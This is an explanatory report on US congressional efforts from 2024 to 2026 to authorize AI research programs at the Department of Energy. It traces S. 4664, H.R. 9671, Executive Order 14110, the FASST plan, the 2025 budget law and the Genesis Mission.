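# Bills in Congress to Authorize Artificial Intelligence Programs at the US Department of Energy

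## What the Department of Energy could already do, and why a new law was sought

Since 2023, members of Congress have introduced several bills to give the US Department of Energy (DOE) a standing artificial intelligence (AI) research program, places to test AI systems, and a duty to assess their dangers. The best known is the Department of Energy AI Act (S. 4664), which Senators Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska introduced in July 2024. A Senate committee approved it, but the full Senate never voted on it.

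DOE already had some authority to work on AI when the two senators wrote their bill. Congress had ordered an AI research program in 2021, President Biden had added duties to test AI models in 2023, and the department had drawn up its own large plan. The case for a new law therefore depends on what those measures left out and what a statute can do that they could not.

### Why an energy department works on AI

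DOE is largely a nuclear weapons and science agency. The administration requested $51 billion in the Department of Energy's *FY 2025 Budget in Brief* (2024), including $25 billion for nuclear security, most of it for weapons, and $8.6 billion for the Office of Science, which funds basic research. Much of the work happens at the 17 National Laboratories. DOE owns them, and contractors run most of them.

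Both missions need very large computers. The United States stopped test explosions of nuclear weapons in 1992, so weapons scientists rely heavily on simulation to judge whether the stockpile still works. The same budget request included $880 million for that simulation and computing. DOE also spent $1.8 billion on the Exascale Computing Project, which prepared for three machines, at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Livermore, that can each perform at least a billion billion operations a second. These machines can train AI models as well as run simulations. The laboratories' experiments also produce scientific data that no company holds, some of it classified.

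Rick Stevens, who headed the computing directorate at Argonne, used these facts to argue that DOE should lead the government's work on AI. His slide presentation to one of the department's advisory committees, *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology* (Stevens, 2024), argued that private companies would not meet the needs of science and national security by themselves, and that any government attempt to regulate AI would need expertise independent of the industry. *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024), an article from the American Institute of Physics, reports that he told the committee companies were interested in scientific models, but "they can't afford to do it." Stevens was speaking for a laboratory that stood to gain, and his claim about what companies could afford was a judgment made in 2024. The point about classified data is stronger, because a company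 can't train on data it isn't allowed to see.

Concentrating that data also creates a security risk. In *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (Axios, 2024), technology policy analyst Divyansh Kaushik said that if DOE alone housed the classified models, an adversary would have "a single point of attack" from which to extract secrets.

### Authorization, appropriation and the path of a bill

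Congress normally funds a program in two steps. First, it passes an authorization, a law that creates a program or defines what an agency may and must do, and that often sets a ceiling on later funding. Then it passes an appropriation, a law that provides money the agency may spend. This order comes from House and Senate rules, according to *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide. The Constitution requires only that a law provide the money.

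This makes the rule weaker than it sounds. A House member can object to an unauthorized item in a spending bill, and the chair can strike it, but the House can waive the rule in advance. The Senate's version applies mainly to floor amendments by individual senators. Once Congress has enacted an appropriation, the agency can spend it whether or not an authorization came first. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2023*, $510 billion of that year's appropriations went to activities whose funding authorizations had expired. The 1977 law that founded DOE also calls for the department's appropriations to be newly authorized every year. Saturno treats this as an instruction from Congress to itself, which Congress is free to disregard.

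Congress also authorizes some sums that it never appropriates. For the Office of Science, the U.S. Code's *Authorization of appropriations* allows about $10.07 billion in fiscal year 2025, but the president requested $8.6 billion in his budget.

An authorization begins as a bill. A member introduces it, and the chamber refers it to the committee that handles the subject. The Senate referred S. 4664 to the Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, which Manchin chaired, on 10 July 2024, the same day it was introduced. Committee members can amend a bill, or replace its whole text with a substitute amendment, before they vote on sending it to the full chamber. If they approve it, it becomes a reported bill and goes on the chamber's calendar. The reported version of the U.S. Senate's *S. 4664* (2024) has calendar number 631, but the bill did not become law.

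A bill with that number may still not become law. The chamber has to take it up and pass it, the other chamber has to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it or Congress has to override a veto, all within one two-year Congress. S. 4664 expired with the other unfinished bills when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and anyone who wanted to revive it had to start over with a new bill.

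### Section 5501, the law already in force

DOE's existing AI program comes from Section 5501 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which took effect on 1 January 2021. Under the text in the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Energy "shall carry out a cross-cutting research and development program" in AI. The word "shall" makes this a duty. The Secretary must coordinate the work across the department and award funds to universities, laboratories, companies and others for research on topics that include:

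- AI that improves large simulations
- the mathematics, statistics and computer science underlying AI
- AI analysis of large scientific datasets that already exist
- automated operation and control systems
- computer hardware designed for AI
- standardized datasets, including ways to cope when data are scarce
- trustworthy AI, which covers explainability, bias, safety and security

The Secretary must also open the laboratories' high-performance computers to this work, upgrade them where necessary and build new capacity.

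This mandate is broad enough that it would cover much of what DOE proposed in 2024, but it covers security and risk less fully. The section names seven offices that must take part. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, isn't one of them, although the Secretary can add any other relevant office. The Secretary must fund research into safety, review the department's own policies for managing risk in AI projects, and send Congress one report on whether applicants for research money should submit a statement on ethics or risk. The section doesn't require DOE to test AI models built by others.

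Section 5501 authorized $200 million for fiscal year 2021, $214 million for 2022, $228.98 million for 2023, $245 million for 2024 and $262.16 million for 2025, or about $1.15 billion over five years. The last of these authorizations expired when fiscal year 2025 ended on 30 September 2025, and the U.S. Code's *Department of Energy artificial intelligence research program*, in a version updated in April 2026, has no figure for any later year. The program has no end date, and Saturno notes that an agency's statutory duties continue after the authorization of funds for them expires.

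The authorization ceiling also doesn't seem to have limited DOE's AI spending much while it lasted. The department requested $455 million for AI in fiscal year 2025, which the AIP article put at 53 percent more than it had spent in 2023. That implies spending of nearly $300 million in 2023, compared with the $229 million authorized. The comparison is rough because DOE's AI total includes nuclear security and other work with a separate legal basis. Still, it suggests that the lack of authorized amounts after 2025 is a weak argument for a new law on its own.

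### The testing duties in Executive Order 14110

President Biden filled part of the gap on testing with Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. Section 4.1(b) of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to develop a plan for AI evaluation tools and testbeds, and to carry it out as far as the law and "available appropriations" allowed. The order defined a testbed as a facility or mechanism equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of tools and technologies.

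At a minimum, the tools had to show whether an AI model could produce outputs that represent nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. They had to be able to assess both current systems and "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do. DOE was also to develop guardrails to reduce these risks, and to consult AI companies, academics, civil society and outside evaluators as appropriate.

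This went well beyond Section 5501, since the subject was now the danger of particular capabilities. By May 2024, Axios reported, NNSA was already evaluating and red-teaming models, which means attacking them deliberately to find out what harmful things they will do. But the order had limits of its own. It brought DOE no new money, and section 4.1(b) did not oblige any company to give DOE a model to test. (A separate section made companies report certain safety test results to the government, through the Commerce Department.)

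The order was also easy to undo. President Trump revoked all of it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The duties in section 4.1(b) lasted less than fifteen months. DOE was no longer required to continue testing, though the revocation did not forbid it.

### FASST, the department's own plan

The laboratories had begun to press for a much larger AI initiative before the executive order. In the summer of 2023 their staff briefed senators on a 200-page report about AI for science, energy and security (Taylor 2023, *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress*). They presented the initiative partly as a successor to the Exascale Computing Project, which was about to end and leave its staff without an obvious next task. Stevens thought it could be "several times or more the scale"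 of that project. He also said that DOE was probably not the right organization to lead on monitoring and regulating AI, though later bills would give it a large role in testing.

DOE announced the plan on 7 May 2024 as Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), and published a roadmap on 16 July, six days after Manchin and Murkowski introduced their bill. Utility Dive, a trade publication, listed four parts from the department's fact sheet:

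1. Prepare scientific datasets so that government, industry and researchers can use them to train and test AI models.
2. Build the next generation of energy-efficient supercomputers and algorithms for AI.
3. Speed up discovery across the sciences.
4. Change how DOE carries out its science, energy and security missions.

The first two are things to build, while the last two are closer to hoped-for results. Foundation models connect them. Developers train these large models on broad data and then adapt them to many tasks. Stevens sketched separate base models for open science and for national security, along with eleven possible models for fields such as materials, particle physics and the electric grid. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence in Science, Security* (2024) said the department would also use the same resources to study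 how AI systems behave at scale and to promote their security and trustworthiness.

DOE published no cost estimate for the initiative in the spring of 2024. Stevens gave none to the advisory committee either, but he expected to need about 2,000 more staff, with around 100 people on each foundation model. Training could "completely consume" both of the Office of Science's exascale computers, so DOE would have to build more for other researchers to keep their access. Kaushik called the $455 million request a starting point and thought the initiative would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years. The Senate bill's figure was lower, at $2.4 billion a year for five years.

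FASST never had a statute of its own. Stevens told the committee that the 2023 executive order gave DOE a mandate to pursue its aims, but only with existing appropriations, so the department could start work but not expand it very far. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024), published that December, still called FASST a "proposed initiative" and asked the public for ideas. The department extended the comment deadline to 17 February 2025, four weeks into the next administration.

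### What a new authorization could and could not add

The clearest benefit of a statute would have been durability. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, as happened to Executive Order 14110, and a department can drop its own initiative with even less formality, but repealing a law takes another act of Congress. A president could also revoke the order that created the Genesis Mission, an AI program for science (White House, 2025).

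A new law could also set a funding target. Defense One's *Senators seek to advance AI capabilities at national labs* (2024) reported a figure of $12 billion over five years for S. 4664. That averages $2.4 billion a year, about nine times what Section 5501 had authorized for 2025. The authorizing committee uses such a figure to show the appropriations committees what it thinks a program is worth. Once enacted, the figure also protects spending up to that level from the objection that Congress never authorized it. An executive order doesn't offer the same protection because, under House precedents, it counts as an authorization only if it derives from a statute.

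S. 4664 would also have added duties and oversight. Section 5501 leaves the Secretary wide discretion and requires only one report to Congress. The bill would have written FASST into law as a central program, along with a program to evaluate AI risks, and required an annual report on progress, findings and spending. Kaushik saw a more practical benefit, telling Axios that with so much money at stake, Congress had a chance to get the laboratories to coordinate their work. DOE could arrange that coordination without a statute, but a legal duty would make it harder to neglect.

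Passing S. 4664 would not have funded FASST. Dabbs (2024) wrote in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* that the initiative needed Congress to find "millions or even billions of dollars." The people planning it had seen this problem a year earlier. Dan Reed, who chaired DOE's advisory committee on scientific computing, said in 2023 that with caps on federal spending in place, the only workable route was an emergency appropriation outside the normal budget process. If Congress had passed only the authorization, DOE would have had new legal duties but no new money to carry them out, and it could not simply have moved money from accounts that Congress had set aside for other purposes.

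## The Manchin-Murkowski bill of 2024 and what the committee changed

When Manchin and Murkowski introduced S. 4664 on 10 July 2024, it authorized $12 billion over five years for AI at DOE. The version their committee sent to the full Senate in November kept the main duties but dropped the money. The two senators had proposed the cut themselves, in an amendment that contained no explanation for it.

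### What the July text required

The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), as introduced, gave the Secretary of Energy 180 days to set up FASST as a centralized AI program. The program had to be consistent with Section 5501, so it would have built on the existing research program instead of replacing it. It had four components:

1. DOE would collect, clean and distribute datasets for training AI, and work with outside organizations on important datasets that it did not hold itself.
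2. It would develop and buy computers for AI, for both classified and unclassified work, and build testbeds for new hardware and software.
3. Within three years, it would develop foundation models for open science and national security, and set up research on the reliability, safety and alignment of AI systems.
4. It would adapt these models to particular problems in science, energy and national security, partly through joint projects with companies, universities and other agencies.

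The laboratories thought the data work was the most important of the four. *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, 2025) transcribes a September 2024 hearing at which Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge National Laboratory said that many people underestimate how much work it takes to organize and label data before a model can learn from them. Senator Angus King of Maine had just read out a poem in which ChatGPT wrongly placed a Texas senator on the committee. Helena Fu, who headed DOE's technology office, used the poem to explain FASST. She said that commercial models learn from what people have written on the internet, while DOE's would learn from scientific data whose origin it could trust. Trustworthy data matter much more for a model that helps to run a power grid than for one that writes poems.

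The bill also required at least eight AI research centers. National Laboratories would compete to host them, and each center would have a director from the laboratory's staff, a research goal, and a technical roadmap for reaching it within seven years. DOE would have to hire and train at least 500 new researchers, a quarter of the 2,000 additional staff that Stevens of Argonne had expected the initiative to need.

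The bill's other sections dealt with energy more than with AI research. DOE would build AI tools for federal permitting, such as tools to extract data from old environmental reviews, draft parts of new ones, and check whether an application is complete. The text covers energy projects in general, including those for critical materials, so a data center would not have qualified just because it ran AI. Norman (2024), in *Senate bill would boost DOE’s work on artificial intelligence*, instead described this as faster permitting for AI projects.

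Another section addressed the queue of power plants waiting to connect to the grid. Manchin said at the hearing that 2.6 million megawatts of generation were waiting an average of five years. The bill gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate transmission, 18 months to begin writing a rule on the use of AI and automation to process connection requests. The rule would make transmission companies share and use good practices "as appropriate." The requirement was fairly weak because the bill set no date for finishing the rule and left room to argue about what was appropriate.

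The bill would also have required DOE to report to Congress within a year on the growth of data centers, the risks of their demand for electricity, and ways to make them more efficient. It would have created an Office of Critical and Emerging Technology to assess American strengths and gaps in fields such as biotechnology and advanced computing. The office would have given Congress an action plan with five years of budget projections and updated it every two years.

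Some of what the bill proposed already existed. When Fu testified, she was running an office with almost the same name as the one in the bill, and she described a permitting pilot that had converted millions of pages of environmental documents into a form that AI can use. The bill's main effect on these two programs would have been to make them permanent and require reports to Congress.

### How far the $12 billion would have gone

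The $2.4 billion a year was more than a quarter of what the president had requested for the whole Office of Science in fiscal year 2025. It covered only the section with FASST, the centers, the researchers and a program on AI risks. The bill authorized no sum for the permitting tools, the data center report or the new office.

The bill reserved at least 10 percent of the money for education and training, or $240 million a year if Congress appropriated the full $2.4 billion. Each center had to receive at least $30 million a year, so eight centers would need at least another $240 million. Together these minimums would have taken a fifth of the total and left $1.92 billion a year for computers, data, models and other work.

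A smaller appropriation would have made the minimums much more restrictive. The training share was a percentage of the appropriation and would have shrunk with it, but the amount for each center was fixed. If Congress had provided $600 million in some year, the centers would have taken 40 percent and training 10 percent, leaving $300 million. Below about $267 million, DOE could not have met both minimums unless it counted training at the centers toward both. The last yearly ceiling under Section 5501, $262 million, was just under that level.

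The award and authorization periods also did not match. A center's award would last five to seven years, and DOE could renew it for five more, but the authorization ran for only five. Congress often funds programs after their authorizations expire, so the centers could still have received money in later years. However, a laboratory that drew up a seven-year roadmap would have been relying on money that Congress had not yet authorized.

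### Two awkward definitions

The bill defined a "foundation model" by five conditions. The model is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (it learns from raw data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and applies across a wide range of contexts. Oddly, the fifth condition is that the model must perform well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

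Read literally, this definition excludes harmless models. A large model that predicts the properties of materials would not be a foundation model under the bill if nobody could easily put it to a dangerous use. Yet the bill ordered DOE to build "best-in-class AI foundation models" for open science, and those would presumably include harmless ones.

The problem probably comes from Executive Order 14110, which used nearly the same five conditions to define a "dual-use foundation model," meaning one with both civilian and dangerous uses. The conditions make sense for that term, but the bill kept them and dropped the words "dual-use." DOE could probably have worked around the mistake, because the same clause also directed it to develop "other AI technologies," which would include a harmless science model.

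The bill defined "frontier AI" as the unexplored leading edge of AI research, including models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. No model can meet that test for long, because a model that surpasses all others becomes the most advanced existing model. The bill also counted any model with more than a trillion parameters, a threshold that is easy to apply but would become outdated. Gleason told the committee that Oak Ridge, working with the chipmaker AMD and Microsoft, had already developed software that could train a trillion-parameter model on its Frontier supercomputer.

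Size is also a poor guide to what a model can do. When Senator John Hoeven of North Dakota asked how to measure AI, Fu called the executive order's measure, the amount of computation used in training, "imperfect." She added that a model's usefulness can matter more than its size. She was not discussing the bill's threshold, but her point applies at least as well to parameter counts.

These flaws would have mattered more in a regulatory bill. If a company's legal duties depended on whether its product was a foundation model, lawyers would dispute every condition in the definition. S. 4664 used the terms mainly to describe research that DOE itself should do, so a loose definition would have done little harm. The committee left both definitions unchanged.

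### The September hearing

The committee discussed the bill at the hearing on 12 September 2024, along with quantum computing and cybersecurity. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *History, Jurisdiction, and a Summary of Activities* (2025) classes the session as an oversight hearing, which reviews an agency's performance, rather than a legislative hearing on particular bills. The witnesses were Fu, Gleason and the policy analyst Divyansh Kaushik. The former Los Alamos director Charles McMillan was also due to testify but had died in a car accident the week before.

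Manchin's first argument for the bill was competition with China. He displayed a chart of each country's share of high-quality AI research papers, with China at 37 percent and the United States at 13, and took it to show how far behind the United States was. Kaushik, who was also very worried about China, said later in the hearing that papers show who leads in basic research, and that American companies' most advanced models were "undisputedly in the lead." He also named the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a strong competitor. The chart is therefore weak evidence that the United States was losing in AI as a whole, though it gives some support to a bill about research.

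Manchin's other argument was better because it didn't depend on who was winning a race. He said companies don't replace government research in areas with no established market, such as nuclear security and genomics. Murkowski raised two more examples, asking what AI could do about thawing permafrost in Alaska and about a deadly landslide a few weeks earlier in Ketchikan, her hometown. Kaushik replied that the private sector often has neither the data nor the incentive to build tools for such problems.

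The bill also had support from outside the Senate. Manchin put into the record a letter from AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron, and a statement from the Energy Sciences Coalition. The five companies design or make chips, memory and computers, and their industry stood to benefit from a bill that ordered DOE to buy more high-performance computers.

*Senators question DOE on AI, data center energy use* (Davidson, 2024) reports that the senators mostly pressed officials on whether DOE's supercomputers could match China's and on the strain that AI puts on the grid. Manchin also asked whether Congress had given money to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, to recreate what DOE already had. Fu and Gleason answered that the agencies complement each other, with NSF training researchers and widening access to computing while DOE runs large facilities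 and team projects.

John Barrasso of Wyoming, the committee's senior Republican, spoke in his opening statement about Chinese espionage at the laboratories and did not discuss S. 4664. He cited a report by Strider Technologies, an intelligence company, which found that the Chinese Communist Party had targeted more than 160 Chinese nationals working at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021. He also accused DOE of classifying an unfavorable study of its own counterintelligence. Manchin said he and Barrasso were already working with the Intelligence Committee on stronger security rules. The bill eventually addressed a version of that concern.

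### Two months' delay and a crowded meeting

The committee had planned to vote on 26 September, but the meeting did not take place. MacKenzie, in *In Pre-Election Push, Congress Sends AI Bills Through Committee*, an article for an advocacy group, expected a Senate committee session on AI legislation that day, and the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Business Meeting* (2024) contains the opening statement Manchin had prepared. The committee's list of business meetings shows none between 31 July and 19 November and does not explain the gap.

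Manchin gave almost the same speech in November. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Energy and Natural Resources Committee Clears Record Amount of Pending Legislation* (2024) reports that the committee approved 75 measures in that meeting, most of them on public lands, forests and water. Manchin said he was "particularly proud" of the AI bill.

How the members voted on S. 4664 is less clear. The Congressional Record's *Committee Meetings* (2024) lists it as favorably reported with a substitute amendment, but gives no vote count and mentions no objections. FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site, lists no votes on the bill either. A committee often explains a bill in a written report, where members who disagree can add their views, but Manchin reported S. 4664 on 21 November without one. The lack of a report probably had nothing to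 do with the bill itself, since the committee reported 75 bills without written reports during that Congress, the same number it had cleared in this one meeting.

The silence is therefore poor evidence that everyone agreed. Nor is there a recorded objection to the bill for the sponsors to have answered.

### What the substitute changed

The committee posted the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* separately, under the names of Manchin and Murkowski. Its definitions and all of its operative sections match the reported bill, so the committee adopted the sponsors' own rewrite and did not impose a different one on them. The main differences from July are these:

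| Subject | July 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the AI program | $2.4 billion a year for five years | No amount |
| Education and training | At least 10 percent of the money | No set share |
| New researchers | At least 500 | At least 500 |
| AI centers | At least eight, with at least $30 million a year each | At least eight, with no minimum funding |
| Choice of centers | Competition among laboratories | Competition, with at least one center for applied energy and attention to geography, where practicable |
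| AI for permitting | DOE builds the tools | DOE also shares its code, training data and source documents with federal agencies |
| Foreign visitors to laboratories | No provision | Counterintelligence review of some visitors |

The amended bill kept nearly all the original duties but removed the funding amount that would have guided the appropriations committees. Congress could still have appropriated money for the program. DOE would still have had to set up eight centers, hire 500 people and develop foundation models within three years. A new clause required the Secretary to consider using existing public and private resources, apparently to reduce the cost.

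On the other hand, dropping the minimum for each center meant that DOE could have opened eight modest centers even if Congress appropriated little money.

Manchin's speech offers a possible reason for the cut. He warned that several of the day's bills would "carry a score," meaning they would cost the government money, and said he would not let them go further until someone found a way to pay for them. He didn't name the bills. Sponsoring a $12 billion authorization would have been awkward for a chairman taking that position, and the cut may have been meant to help the bill move.

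This is a guess, and it has a weakness. S. 4664 only authorized money, so it would not have been a problem in the first place if Manchin meant just bills that spend money directly.

The July text dealt mainly with science and national security, the work of the Office of Science and the NNSA. The substitute added foundation models for applied energy and a center for the offices that work on renewable, fossil and nuclear energy. It also called for the data center report to cover whether an attacker could manipulate data centers to disrupt the power supply.

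The counterintelligence review had little to do with AI. It applied to citizens of countries whose competitive behavior directly threatened national security, according to the intelligence agencies' 2024 threat assessment. If such a person asked for access to a laboratory and DOE's counterintelligence office saw a risk, the office would have to advise the laboratory and, where appropriate, recommend ways to reduce the risk. According to the bill's findings, the laboratories gave access to about 40,000 foreign citizens in fiscal year 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia.

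The laboratories could have ignored the advice, but DOE would have had to tell Congress every quarter how often they did, which would have put some pressure on them. The review also excluded employees of DOE and of the contractors that run the laboratories, so it would have missed some of the people Barrasso was worried about. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2024) describes a similar duty to assess visitors in S. 3162, a bill on testing AI systems for vulnerabilities, which suggests that senators were looking for any suitable bill to add this requirement to.

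This review was also the only item in the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), as reported, that had its own authorization of funds. The bill authorized "such sums as may be necessary" for fiscal years 2024 through 2032, although fiscal year 2024 had ended seven weeks before the bill was reported.

### No vote in the full Senate

The Senate placed the bill on its calendar as number 631 on 21 November, six weeks before the 118th Congress ended. LegiList, a bill tracker, shows no action after that.

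That was enough time for the Senate to take up some bills from the same meeting. It can do this by unanimous consent, without a long debate, if no senator objects. The Congressional Record's *The Calendar* (2024) shows it doing so on 17 December for S. 5005, on money for restoring the San Joaquin River, which had calendar number 640. The Congressional Record shows the same the next day for S. 4576, on conserving water in the Colorado River, which had number 629. So neither the late date nor the lack of a written report made action impossible. Senators often object in private, and it isn't known whether anyone objected here or whether the sponsors ever asked for unanimous consent.

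The bill may have had too few people pushing for it. AIP's *Department of Energy AI Act* lists one cosponsor, Murkowski, a Republican. When the Congress ended on 3 January 2025, the bill came off the calendar and Manchin, its main sponsor, left the Senate. Murkowski stayed on the committee under a new chairman, Mike Lee of Utah.

Some later summaries of the bill are out of date. BABL AI's *U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance AI Research and Innovation* describes it as still active in mid-2025 and lists the 10 percent for workforce development among its provisions. The bill had died about six months earlier, and the sponsors had removed the workforce share before then.

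## Research programs after 2024: the House bill, the budget law and the Genesis Mission

Before S. 4664 received its committee vote, the House took up a smaller bill on the same subject. Representatives Brandon Williams, a New York Republican, and Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, introduced H.R. 9671 on 18 September 2024, and the House Science Committee approved it on 25 September. Neither bill became law, but in 2025 Congress funded part of the work they described. President Trump then launched a much larger program by executive order.

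### The House bill of 2024

The Senate bill would have set up FASST beside Section 5501, leaving DOE with two overlapping AI programs in two laws, each with its own list of duties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) used a tidier method. It would have replaced Section 5501 with a longer version and added a Section 5502 requiring a report on electricity for data centers.

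The rewritten section kept the old research topics and added the development of "advanced artificial intelligence systems" for science, energy and national security. That phrase covered roughly what the FASST plan called foundation models, though FASST doesn't appear in the text. Williams and Bonamici left "advanced" undefined, which let DOE decide what counted and avoided the trouble Manchin and Murkowski had with their definitions.

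The bill would also have required DOE to:

- set up at least one data center testbed, for hardware and algorithms that use less energy or can adjust when they use it
- support shared resources such as scientific datasets, benchmarks and "self-driving labs," where software runs the experiments
- support at least two AI research institutes
- study how AI could speed up permits for energy projects
- draw up a taxonomy of the AI safety and security risks relevant to its missions
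- write a strategic plan with short-term and long-term goals and an estimate of the resources needed

The Senate bill required more of DOE on most of these subjects. It required eight centers, compared with two institutes in the House bill, and 500 new researchers, while the House bill said only that DOE "may" hire and train people. It also gave DOE three years to develop foundation models, for which the House bill set no deadline. The House bill contains a minor drafting error, since it requires "the Director" to send the strategic plan to Congress, but the program has no director.

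The bills differed most in how much money they authorized. H.R. 9671 authorized $300 million a year from fiscal year 2025 through 2030, or $1.8 billion in total. The yearly amount was an eighth of the Senate bill's original figure, only 14 percent more than Section 5501 already allowed for 2025, and less than the $455 million DOE had requested for all its AI work that year. The House program would have needed little new money, but it could not have funded anything like the initiative the laboratories wanted. When the senators removed their figure in November, the House's $300 million became the only yearly amount for AI research left in either bill.

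The committee adopted three amendments, all by voice vote. The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* describes the first only as a manager's amendment from Williams, which usually means a package of changes the bill's sponsor has already negotiated. The other two concerned electricity. Haley Stevens of Michigan added a requirement to consult state and local governments on the Section 5502 report, and Summer Lee of Pennsylvania added an assessment of how new data centers affect the public's supply of power. The committee then approved the bill by voice vote, so there is no tally, but the bill's sponsors from both parties and the two adopted Democratic amendments suggest that it wasn't contentious. The bill expired with S. 4664 on 3 January 2025 without becoming law.

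### What the 2025 budget law paid for

Six months later, Congress put some of this work into the budget law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025. It passed the law through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve a budget bill by a simple majority. Its rules also let senators strike provisions that have little to do with spending or revenue, so reconciliation suits an appropriation better than a long list of new duties.

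The relevant provision of the budget law is section 50404, "Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models." *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that it gave DOE $150 million, mostly to make scientific data usable so that the department could begin work on "self-improving" models for research and engineering. Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization* (2025) says the money is for AI partnerships between the laboratories and private companies. The law separately gave the NNSA $115 million to speed up its nuclear security missions with AI.

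The two tasks in section 50404 are linked, because a model can't learn much from the laboratories' decades of experimental and simulation results until someone has put them into a consistent form. It is less clear what "self-improving" means in practice. One plausible reading comes from Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, who told the House Science Committee in December 2025 that the department had built some workflows in which supercomputers run experiments autonomously and use the results to plan further ones.

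The law enacted the start of the 2024 proposals and little else:

| Subject | S. 4664 as reported | H.R. 9671 as introduced | 2025 budget law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific data | Collect, clean and distribute | Collect, clean and distribute | Clean and prepare |
| AI models | Foundation models within three years | "Advanced" systems, no deadline | First steps toward self-improving models |
| New computers and testbeds | Yes | Yes | No |
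| Research centers | At least eight | At least two institutes | None |
| New researchers | At least 500 | Optional | No target |
| Research on AI risks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Money for civilian AI research | No amount | Authorized $300 million a year | Appropriated $150 million, once |

The budget law provided money directly, which neither bill could have done. The $150 million was half of what the House bill would have authorized for a single year. Together with the NNSA's share, it came to $265 million, slightly more than Section 5501 had authorized for 2025. But it was a single payment, and the law did not commit Congress to pay for the models once DOE had started them.

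### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which launched the Genesis Mission. *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin* (Babin, 2025), delivered to the House Science Committee, describes it as a national initiative to build the world's most advanced platform for speeding up science with AI. DOE leads the mission in collaboration with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

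The order centers on the platform. It directs DOE to bring federal scientific datasets together, train scientific foundation models on them, and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. It also required the department to list at least 20 challenges for the mission, in fields including nuclear energy, critical materials, biotechnology and semiconductors. DOE has since chosen 26. The department's stated goal is to make American research and engineering twice as productive and influential in ten years.

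Much of this resembles FASST, including the emphasis on preparing data. Gil told the committee that "the data is the heart of the equation," and Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge had made a similar point to senators a year earlier. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, also groups the two initiatives together and notes that FASST never got beyond planning.

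An executive order can't create new legal powers, so DOE needs a statute behind its work. Hill Heat is openly hostile to the budget law but concludes that Congress authorized the Genesis Mission in section 50404, which is right for the data and the models. According to PolicyRisk's *DOE's Call* (2025), DOE asked in December 2025 for ideas on a public-private consortium that would curate laboratory data and develop self-improving models, which is almost exactly what the section funds. The order also includes other work, such as agents that automate research and challenges in fields such as nuclear cleanup and the electric grid. Section 5501 has a broad research mandate and probably covers most of that work.

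Neither statute settles how the mission should be run, which matters most for its dealings with companies. IFP reports that members of the Genesis Mission Consortium are expected to contribute computing power, AI usage or expertise, and that they get access to DOE's data and facilities in return. H.R. 9671 would have let DOE accept money from companies but barred "special consideration" in return for a donation. It is arguable whether that clause would have covered an exchange of computing power for data, but Congress would at least have set a rule.

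### Where the money came from

The order committed no funding. In December 2025 DOE announced $320 million in awards for the mission, mostly to the laboratories. The awards included $30 million to Argonne for a consortium on self-improving models and $40 million across four laboratories for the American Science Cloud, which will host models and data for other researchers. Babin credited the budget law with "helping to kickstart Genesis," but the law's $150 million for civilian research could have covered less than half of these awards.

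A second round followed in 2026. *The Genesis Mission*, a notice to researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, lists a call for proposals worth $293.76 million, with awards of $500,000 to $5 million. By October 2026 the first-year total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The two rounds total about $614 million, roughly twice the yearly ceiling in the House bill. The department reached that level without any new authorization, which again suggests that such ceilings have had little influence on its AI spending.

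The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives a much larger total, which combines commitments from many agencies. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, counts about 15 agencies. Companies have committed another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. These sums are not DOE appropriations, and they don't show that science as a whole has more money. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that the White House's senior science adviser expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027.

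According to IFP, most of the money for DOE's own awards comes from its regular annual appropriations, including the Office of Science's budget and funds that the laboratories use for research they choose. Scientists had worried about this from the start. When DOE announced new offices in late 2025, one longtime observer of the department told the journalist Cho, "We can't abandon the rest of science."

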